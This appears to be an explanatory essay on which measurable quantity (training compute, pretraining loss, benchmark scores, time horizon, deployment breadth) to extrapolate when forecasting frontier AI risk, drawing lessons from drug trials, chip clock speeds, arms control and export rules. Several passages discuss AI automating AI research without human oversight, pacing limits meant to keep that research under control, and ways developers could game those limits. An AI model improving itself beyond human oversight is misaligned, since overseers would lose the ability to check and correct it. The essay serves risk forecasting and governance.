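# Choosing which variable to extrapolate when projecting frontier AI risk

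## What a risk projection extrapolates

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous next year's models will be, so people who project the risk take a quantity they can measure today and extend its past trend into the future. That quantity is the projection's trend variable. Common choices are the computing power used to train a model, the model's size, its test scores, the length of the tasks it can finish, and how widely people use it.

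These quantities do not always move together. From 2023 to late 2025, the skill of OpenAI's models at predicting text, a standard measure, barely changed, while their scores on problem-solving tests climbed steeply. Two forecasters looking at the same models could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about where the risk was heading. Both would have measured correctly, but at different points in the making of a model. Understanding the difference requires knowing how developers build models and put them to use.

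### How developers build and use a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers choose the structure of the function, and a training procedure sets the parameters, so the model's abilities are not written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model makes a mistake, the procedure adjusts the strength of the connections inside it to improve its performance.

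Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and is scored on the probability it gave to the fourth. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that a model's intelligence comes from this simple process and that the many other techniques mostly harness it.

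A freshly pretrained model continues text. Developers then train it to answer questions and carry out instructions, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward for good attempts and shifts towards the behaviour that earned the reward. The reward can come from a program that checks whether code runs or whether the answer to a maths problem is right. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model, which supplies tools and files, lets it apply the knowledge.

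Running a trained model is called inference. A single answer takes far less computing than training did, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, estimates that the total computing used for inference on widely used systems can exceed the computing used to train them by as much as several orders of magnitude. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, also use extra computing during inference to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics, coding and science.

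Release is the developer's decision to let outsiders use the model. Usually the model stays on the company's computers and customers use it through an app or a programming interface, so the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. Some developers publish the parameters instead, after which nobody can recall the model and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A company may also already be using a model internally that it hasn't released.

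This sequence explains the split in OpenAI's record, because pretraining loss is measured before the reinforcement learning stage and test scores are measured on the finished model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes OpenAI's progress over those years almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Those gains raised the models' scores on the capability index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many tests, but left the loss nearly flat. Pretraining progress has since picked up again, so a forecaster who had assumed in 2025 that it was over would have been wrong within months.

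### FLOP, benchmarks and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One such operation is, for example, adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. Counts for leading models reach 10²⁵ (ten million billion billion) FLOP and beyond. Two counts may not cover the same work, because most estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the count under the European Union's AI Act also includes later training and the generation of synthetic data.

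A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a well-known example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share answered correctly.

A scaling law is a regularity that connects what developers put into a model with how well it performs. Researchers have found that pretraining loss falls along a power law as compute grows. In its simplest form, with C for training compute and L for loss,

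L = a × C^(−b),

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from completed training runs. Under this formula each doubling of compute shrinks the loss by the same fraction, whether the developer starts small or large. If b were 0.05, a value picked only for illustration, every doubling would cut the loss by about 3.4 per cent. Regularity of this kind is what makes loss useful inside a laboratory: as Kaplan points out, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

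Practical abilities follow compute less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will show a leap even if the underlying skill grew gradually. The article on compute thresholds accepts this possibility but argues that people often care about all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. That seems right for risk work. Even a forecaster who knows next year's training compute exactly may not know which year a model will first be able to do a particular dangerous thing.

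### From resources to harm

Each of the usual trend variables measures one part of the chain that links a developer's spending to damage in the world. In the case of attacks on computer systems, the developer first spends money on chips and data (resources). The resulting model can find flaws in software (capability). Customers, some of them criminals, get access to the model (use). The developer's filters refuse some requests, and defenders repair some of the flaws before attackers can exploit them (safeguards). The attacks that still succeed cause the damage (harm).

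| Link | Variables that measure it | Earliest point at which someone can know the value |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Training compute; parameter count | Before training, from the developer's plans |
| Resources turning into capability | Pretraining loss | During pretraining |
| Capability | Benchmark scores; combined indices; time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a stated success rate | When someone tests the trained model |
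| Use | Deployment breadth: how many people and systems use a model, for what, and with what permissions | When use begins, often at release |
| Safeguards | None of the usual candidates | When someone attacks or audits them |
| Harm | Counts of incidents and losses | After the damage |

An analyst who extrapolates a variable near the top of the table gets more warning but learns less about harm. Training compute is the clearest example. Lawmakers favor it because a developer can estimate it before a run starts and an outsider can verify it afterwards. But models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and small models can be dangerous too. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical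 warfare agents. A projection based on the compute of frontier language models would have missed this risk.

In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar three-stage chain: a capability exists somewhere, then organisations deploy it, then society changes. They treat inputs such as training compute as a supplementary rule of thumb, outside the main sequence. They argue that inputs are comparatively easy to observe but do not uniquely determine capability, and that setting a threshold on an input gives developers an incentive to game it.

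How much warning a variable gives also depends on how quickly the later links follow, and that interval has varied widely. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. People projecting job losses might still be able to assume years between capability and effect. A cyberattack needs one capable model and one determined user, so the interval could be close to zero.

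Safeguards counteract the other links in the chain, so capability can rise while harm stays level, or harm can jump without any new capability because a safeguard failed. Any projection that goes directly from capability to harm therefore contains an assumption about safeguards, usually an unstated one. Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so use inside a company feeds back into capability, and this can start before the public hears of the model.

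### Extending a line

Extrapolating means fitting a line to past measurements and extending it beyond the last one. When a quantity grows by multiplication, forecasters usually draw the line on a logarithmic scale. Equal steps up the axis then represent equal multiples, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

Suppose the best available model scores 10 points on a test in January 2025, 20 in July 2025, 40 in January 2026 and 80 in July 2026. The score doubles every six months. If V is the latest value and d the doubling time, the projected value after a time t is V × 2^(t/d). January 2028 is eighteen months after the last measurement, so the projected score doubles three more times, to 640. The formula also gives the date when the score would reach a chosen value. If a forecaster thinks a model scoring 1,000 points would be dangerous, the score must grow 12.5-fold from 80. That takes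 about 3.6 doublings, so the projected date is around the end of April 2028.

Small changes in assumptions can change these projections a lot. A straight line through the same four points, which adds a fixed amount every half-year, gives about 141 for January 2028 instead of 640. A doubling time of eight months instead of six moves the 1,000-point date to December 2028. Real forecasts are also sensitive to such choices. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and ten years later he revised the period to two years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies the count by 1,024 and the second by 32.

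A single trend line sometimes fits the data poorly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined segments to OpenAI's loss, a shallow one and then a much steeper one from early 2026. Extending the steep segment relies on a few months of data, while averaging over the whole period assumes that the recent change does not matter.

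Whether AI progress appears to have accelerated can depend on the metric. Several metrics that Epoch AI examined showed capabilities improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived. But a single straight line best fit the index it built from WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on conditions like these. If so, the results differed because the metrics covered different kinds of tasks, not because any metric was faulty.

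Extrapolating a trend also assumes that whatever produced it will keep producing it. Sarma and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, since it cannot be used to predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The assumption is easier to judge when the cause is known, but people often disagree about the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the trend in Epoch AI's index roughly doubled its slope in 2024, and that the change came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. Many people credited the later jump to AI coding agents, which were helping to build new models. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Both explanations fit the same data, but they imply different futures. Progress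 could keep accelerating if AI is speeding up AI research, whereas a new training method that each company adopts once would raise the pace to a new level, where it would stay.

### What the projections are for

Developers and governments use projections to decide when to have safeguards ready. If a defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks takes a year to build, work on it has to start a year before the capability arrives, so the trend variable has to predict the capability at least that far ahead. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the decision. Security measures should be based on capability, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have it, while labour policy can wait for observed effects on jobs. They also want concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems finishing software projects of several weeks on their own.

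Lawmakers use trend variables to decide which models a rule covers. A rule with a compute threshold, for instance, applies to models whose training compute exceeds a set amount. Lawmakers can use a projection to estimate how many models will cross the threshold in later years and whether it will still separate the dangerous models from the rest.

The most demanding use is pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that they stop at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models has reached a milestone. Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Because a trend line describes only what happens if nobody slows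 down, it can give a rough date for reaching such a limit but cannot by itself show how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Sarma and colleagues therefore ask forecasters for conditional projections of how the trajectory would change under different policies and levels of investment.

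## What a trend variable must do for a given harm

Before choosing a trend variable, a forecaster has to settle which harm to project, which decision depends on the projection, and how much warning decision-makers will need. "Risk from frontier AI" is too broad because it covers harms that need different variables. For example, the number of people who let AI agents spend their money is weak evidence of whether an amateur could make a biological weapon.

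### Three harms, three variables

The answers differ a great deal between misuse by people with little expertise, AI automating AI research without human oversight, and failures of agents in very wide use. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks through other software, for instance by sending email or making purchases.)

| Harm | Decision | When the warning must arrive | Quantity closest to the harm |
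|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by novices | Whether to release a model, with what safeguards, and whether to publish its parameters | Before release, with enough time to build the safeguards | How much the model raises a novice's chance of success |
| Automated AI research without oversight | Whether to slow training or the company's internal use of its models | Before AI does most of the research, possibly before any release | The share of research that AI does, and how much of it people can check |
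| Failures of widely used agents | What permissions agents get and how fast their use expands | Before each expansion | The number of agents and their permissions, combined with their failure rate |

For novices, the variable should measure how much a model helps someone who would otherwise fail. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a method in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare the success rates. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent succeeded without the model and 20 per cent with it, the model would have added 15 percentage points. Models' scores on an expert biology exam could rise for years without changing that gap, for example if novices kept failing at laboratory work that the models could not help with.

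Automated research is the harm that Kaplan wants pacing to prevent. A capability score measures at most part of the danger, which also depends on how well humans oversee AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Outsiders will struggle to check such figures. The evaluators behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had unusually deep access to the company, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

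For agents in wide use, a capability trend can even mislead forecasters about whether harm will rise or fall. Suppose 10 million agents each take 20 actions a day and one action in a million does serious damage, which makes 200 damaging actions a day. If a better model halves the error rate and attracts ten times as many users, the daily number rises to 1,000. A forecaster who followed only the error rate would have expected less harm. Agents that run on the same model may also share a fault, so that many of them fail on the same day.

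### What to require of a variable

A good variable responds to every way the danger can grow. Pretraining loss does not, because it misses the gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. An experiment with novices meets this requirement because the participants use the finished model with its tools, so an improvement from any stage of development can show up in their results.

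A trend variable must also be measurable early enough to act on. Training compute easily meets this requirement, but data on how people use AI and on its economic effects meet it poorly. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends such data as generally more meaningful than benchmark scores but concedes that they lag. How much the lag matters depends on the harm. It matters less when a company can expand an agent's use in stages and watch for failures than when a developer publishes a model's parameters, which it cannot take back.

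A trend variable also needs enough range left to register further progress. On Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a 57-subject test, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Another year at that pace, about 14 points a year, would have taken the score past 100, but GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Training compute has no such ceiling. The problem already affects measurement of the second harm. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

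Ideally, a one-unit increase in the trend variable means the same thing at every level. A novice's success rate has this property, because going from 5 to 6 per cent adds one success per hundred attempts, and so does going from 50 to 51. Benchmark scores usually lack it, because the last ten questions a model learns to answer may be much harder than the first ten.

Resistance to gaming matters most when a variable is used to set a limit. Pachocki's proposed limits would stop developers from training models that predict text too well. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could evade such a limit by making a model that never uses the letter Z. A model that gives every Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing one, however capable it is otherwise, because the loss formula uses the logarithm of each probability. Auditors would notice this trick, but a change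 in how the model splits text into pieces, or a switch to a different training objective, might be hard to classify as cheating. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, describe a cruder quantity that would resist gaming, which is the total computing power a company uses, with no exemptions. Relabelling a project could not reduce that total. They still prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety.

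The hardest requirement to check is a stable link between the variable and the harm. A variable may have tracked the danger for years only because everyone was building models in the same way. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives a medical example. Blood pressure may be a good stand-in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol, which can protect the heart in another way.

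### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Doctors call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint. They use one when the outcome they care about, often death, would take too long to observe or require too many patients. Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed a strict definition: a measurement is a surrogate, for a particular set of treatments, if testing whether the treatments affect the measurement is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome. He turned this into two conditions. With λ for the death rate at time t, S for the patient's record on the surrogate up to that time, and x for the treatment, they are

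λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t).

The inequality requires only that the surrogate carry some information about the risk of death, as any risk factor does. The equation is much stricter. Once a doctor knows the patient's record on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction of death. In other words, the treatments may affect survival only through the surrogate.

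Prentice examines using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening studies. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women die at the same rate after a diagnosis of advanced cancer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats (ventricular premature beats) have a higher risk of sudden death. Doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began randomly assigning patients in June 1987 to one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo.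 Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment.

Before this, every patient went through a trial period on the drugs, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed could continue. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had qualified. The investigators therefore knew that the drugs worked on the measured sign in the people they were studying. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial but continued with moricizine until August 1991, when excess deaths ended that part too.

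*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), an article in The American Journal of Cardiology, notes that the existing data on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients without any sign of this effect. The effect became visible only through comparison with a control group. Statisticians now call this pattern the surrogate paradox, which *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines as a treatment improving the surrogate but worsening the outcome, even though the two normally go together. One explanation is that a treatment can affect survival directly. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a drug whose long-term risk of lethal toxicity never appears in the surrogate.

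In AI, the treatment corresponds to how developers build or restrict models, the surrogate to the trend variable, and death to the harm. Prentice's equation then requires two models with the same value of the variable to be equally dangerous, however their developers reached that value. Pretraining loss seems to fail this test, judging from GPT-4o and o3, at least where danger follows capability. The equation matters less for a forecast that assumes methods will stay the same. A variable that merely correlates with the danger can be enough there, just as extra heartbeats did predict death in untreated patients. Correlation is no longer enough once developers change their methods or a government restricts the variable.

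The main weakness of the analogy is that no trial links any of these variables to an AI catastrophe. Nobody can run a controlled trial of fast AI progress, and there are no outcomes to count for a catastrophe that has never happened. Prentice's equation can be tested only with data on both the surrogate and the true outcome. Agent failures come closest to providing such data, because small failures are frequent enough to compare with the number of agents in use. An experiment with novices can link access to a model with success in a simulation, but a simulation still differs from a real attack. For automated research without oversight, the link rests almost entirely on argument.

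AI methods also change much faster than drugs. CAST compared fixed treatments, while a developer may adopt a new kind of training every year, and each change could break an earlier relationship. Even in medicine, Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, citing a large trial in which improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that his conditions for a valid surrogate are hard to verify, and are equivalent to his definition of one only when the outcomes have only two possible values.

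### Goodhart's law

Unlike the extra heartbeats that doctors counted, AI developers can change their behaviour in response to being measured. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is slightly misleading. The measurement may remain accurate even as its relationship to the thing it stood for breaks down.

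This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous-capability test is its true ability plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A developer trains many versions and releases one that scores 4 points below the average, because a rule forbids higher scores. On average, that version's true ability is only 2 points below. The other 2 points are error, which the developer selected for by following the rule. Deliberate gaming, as with the letter Z, widens the gap further.

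A limit on how low pretraining loss may go also gives developers more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, which would raise capability at a given loss. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, because a company that abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. They still favour a limit on loss because they expect the time gained to outweigh the faster progress later.

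A forecaster who tracks a variable privately gives developers no incentive to distort it. That incentive arises when developers advertise their scores or lawmakers write a threshold into a rule, so the same variable can be reliable enough for a forecast but too easily distorted for use in a law.

### Can capability have a scale?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that mean the same at every level. Lewis reasons that claims about the size of improvements, such as that progress is exponential or that a new model was a big leap, need an interval scale. On such a scale, every step is the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Saying that a model is twice as capable also requires a true zero.

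Lewis then distinguishes two links. The first is between a test score and whatever the test measured, such as skill at answering maths questions. The second is between that skill and what people care about, which is being good at maths. Scores can rank pupils even when these links are loose. For example, a pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four. But scores can show how much better only if both links are almost as exact as a physical law, and nobody would call the first pupil 50 per cent better at maths.

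The remaining premise is that every existing measure of AI capability fails at one of these links. With a benchmark, the value of a point depends on the task. An autopilot may be useless until its score is within a fraction of a per cent of perfect, while a system that only occasionally made a scientific breakthrough could already be transformative. The spacing of a combined index such as Epoch AI's depends on the curve its designers assume between ability and score, and other curves fit the data about as well. Halving a model's prediction error does not make it twice as capable, just as halving a person's reaction time would not make them twice as clever. Time horizon has a real zero, but treating capability as proportional to it gives odd results. By Lewis's figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, so that single update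 would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

These charts therefore don't directly show the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, which seems to confirm the acceleration in Epoch AI's own index that year. Lewis suggests that both accelerations may instead reflect a change in the tests, since newer tasks focus on reasoning and distinguish more finely between reasoning models than older tasks did, but calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

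The best reply is that many decisions need a date, and forecasting a date does not require a scale with equal intervals. Suppose an index stands at 150 and rises 12 points a year, while time horizon stands at 8 hours and doubles with every 6 points on the index. A forecaster worried about models that score 174 expects them in two years. A second forecaster worries about models with a time horizon of 128 hours, which is four doublings away. At two doublings a year, that also takes two years. The dates match even though the index grows linearly and the horizon grows exponentially, because any rescaling that preserves order also preserves when the trend crosses a given threshold.

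As well as an ordering, the forecaster needs a quantity that has changed regularly over time. Lewis points out that a plain ranking of models would make a terrible scale, because a company could produce apparent progress by splitting one advance into a hundred small releases. The forecaster also has to choose a curve, which affects the forecast. A straight line through the horizon in hours, for example, would give a date more than two years away. But forecasters can test a choice of curve on past data without deciding whether equal steps represent equal capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods this way. Some of them first predicted an intermediate measure, such as a model's general performance across benchmarks, and then used it to predict the scores of agents.

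Lewis accepts that extending a trend to a threshold is "fine in itself". The difficulty is then showing that the danger begins at 174 points, or at 128 hours. This favours variables that describe the harm directly. Lewis recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones, and for cybersecurity suggests indicators such as the number of incidents and the price of insurance. A biosecurity official can judge whether it is acceptable for one novice in five to complete a simulated attack, but could not act on a score of 174 index points until someone had found out what models at that level can do.

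## Past forecasts and rules that tracked the wrong quantity

Forecasters and governments chose trend variables long before frontier AI existed, and some of those variables later stopped tracking what these groups cared about. Examples come from computer chips, nuclear missiles, export law and early AI forecasts, all old enough that we can see what went wrong.

### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps timed by an internal clock. Its clock speed is the number of steps per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Buyers long judged a computer's speed by its clock speed, and chip makers advertised it. In December 2000 Intel presented a new transistor that it planned to use in 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (Bekker, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, 2000). Six months later Intel (2001) forecast processors with a billion transistors and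 speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007.

These forecasts extended a trend with a good physical explanation, which engineers call Dennard scaling. The power that a chip spends on switching its transistors is roughly proportional to

N × C × V² × f,

where N is the number of transistors, C the capacitance of each (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. When engineers made transistors 30 per cent smaller in each dimension, twice as many fitted in the same area, the capacitance of each fell by 30 per cent, and they could switch about 40 per cent faster. Engineers also cut the voltage by 30 per cent. Multiplying these changes gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 0.96. Each new generation therefore offered twice the transistors and 40 per cent more speed for the same power.

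Then the voltage stopped falling fast enough, because transistors built for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. *Getting Gigascale Chips*, an article published in October 2003, concluded that chips would need a prohibitive amount of power if voltage fell by only 15 per cent per generation while clock speed kept rising by 40 per cent. By the formula above, power would rise by about 42 per cent per generation and quadruple in four generations. A Pentium 4 running at 3.2 GHz already consumed about 75 watts.

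Clock speeds levelled off. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) lists a 4.7 GHz chip as a possible exception, but that was less than half the speed Intel had planned to reach by 2010. Manufacturers put their extra transistors into several processors, or cores, on one chip. AnandTech contrasts Intel's talk of "the 10 GHz space" in 2002 with an Intel presentation from early 2004, which described 2005 to 2010 as the era of multi-core chips. Intel's *Keynote Transcript* shows that by September 2004 the company was promoting parallel processing as a turning point for the whole industry.

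A program whose steps must run one after another gains nothing from a second core. If a fifth of a program's work has to run in sequence, four cores make it 2.5 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than five times as fast. Programmers who had counted on 10 GHz therefore had to rewrite their programs or accept slower ones. Anyone who judged computing power by clock speed alone after 2004 would have made the opposite mistake and concluded that progress had almost stopped, although computers kept getting more powerful for work that could be divided among cores.

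A forecaster who had plotted chip power alongside clock speed would have had reason to doubt the clock-speed trend while it still held. Chip makers had pushed speed harder than Dennard scaling allowed, and the National Research Council shows chip power rising exponentially for years before it reached a plateau. In November 2001, five months after the 20 GHz forecast, Intel research director Gerald Marcyk acknowledged "fundamental problems" with power consumption, heat and current leakage, according to Scoop's *Breakthrough In Chip Transistor Design* (2001).

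### Missile launchers under SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, one of the accords from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It limited launchers, meaning the silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles and the launch tubes on submarines. Counting launchers made sense when each held one missile with one warhead, because the number of launchers then matched the number of targets a country's missiles could strike. Satellites could also photograph silos, but they couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone.

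Counted by missiles, the Soviet arsenal grew quickly during the SALT I talks while the American one stayed the same size. *SALT 1*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the American force at 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones, unchanged since 1967. Soviet intercontinental missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, with about 200 more added each year.

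The United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. Counting launchers misses this change. If the United States had put three warheads on half of its 1,710 missiles and left one on each of the rest, its warhead total would have doubled from 1,710 to 3,420 without any new launchers.

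According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Interim Agreement did not address warhead numbers or bombers. The agreement's text, reprinted by the National Academies, bars both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but lets them modernise their existing missiles. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, the continuing growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of both SALT I and its successor, SALT II.

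The launcher limit still ruled out a large Soviet buildup. At 200 missiles a year, five more years of building would have added about 1,000. But competition continued in the number of warheads per missile, which the limit did not cover.

The problem was visible at the time. The start of the talks slipped from autumn 1968 to autumn 1969, and during that year the United States successfully tested MIRVs, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union. Negotiators therefore knew well before they agreed to limit launchers that a country could add warheads without adding launchers. The level American total was also a clue, since a country that spends heavily on its missile force without adding missiles must be improving something else.

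### Export controls on computers and chips

The US government has long restricted exports of powerful computers because they can help other countries design weapons and break codes. For years it set the limit in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a score calculated from a machine's specifications. The score separated sensitive machines from ordinary ones while only a few specialised computers scored highly.

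Ordinary computers kept catching up with the export limit. In one revision the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, raised the limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, almost sevenfold. If computers double in speed every 18 months, an increase of that size lasts about four years. Whenever the limit lags behind the market, exporters need licences for ordinary machines, and officials have less time to review dangerous sales. Anyone could spot the lag by comparing the limit with the computers on sale.

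The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) also replaced the formula. It adopted adjusted peak performance, which counts trillions of floating-point operations per second and weights them by type of processor. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the change the previous December. Even with a better formula, the limit became outdated, and the agency's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the new limit too.

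Controls on AI chips failed in a different way. The October 2022 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) summarises in its revision a year later, covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. It restricted a chip only if the chip exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The rule used both thresholds because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, which makes a fast chip with slow connections less useful.

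The rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either one. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, developed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, reducing the interconnect bandwidth but keeping most of the processing performance. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy close substitutes for the chips the US government had meant to deny them.

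The October 2023 revision dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the new rule restricts a chip if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected the density threshold to cover the A800 and H800.

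A density threshold also makes it harder to replace one restricted chip with several weaker ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks US officials may have feared this kind of substitution. A chip that scores 4,800, the original performance threshold, and measures 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. Two chips of half the size would score only 2,400 each but would still have a density of 6. CSET suggests that officials wanted to control data-centre chips scoring as little as 1,600, and added density and intended use as criteria to avoid also restricting gaming chips and discontinued models. A manufacturer could still split the design into four chips that score 1,200 each, below the 1,600 floor, but a customer would have to buy and connect all four to replace the original.

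Officials could have foreseen this failure from the wording of the 2022 rule by asking which of the two features a manufacturer could reduce with the least harm to the customer. They would have identified interconnect bandwidth. The revised rule requires exporters to notify officials before selling certain chips that fall just below the thresholds, which gives officials a better chance of anticipating the next workaround.

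### Comparing computers with the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tracked how many operations per second a computer could perform for a given price. He expected human-level machines at about the time that affordable computers matched the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing and projected that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

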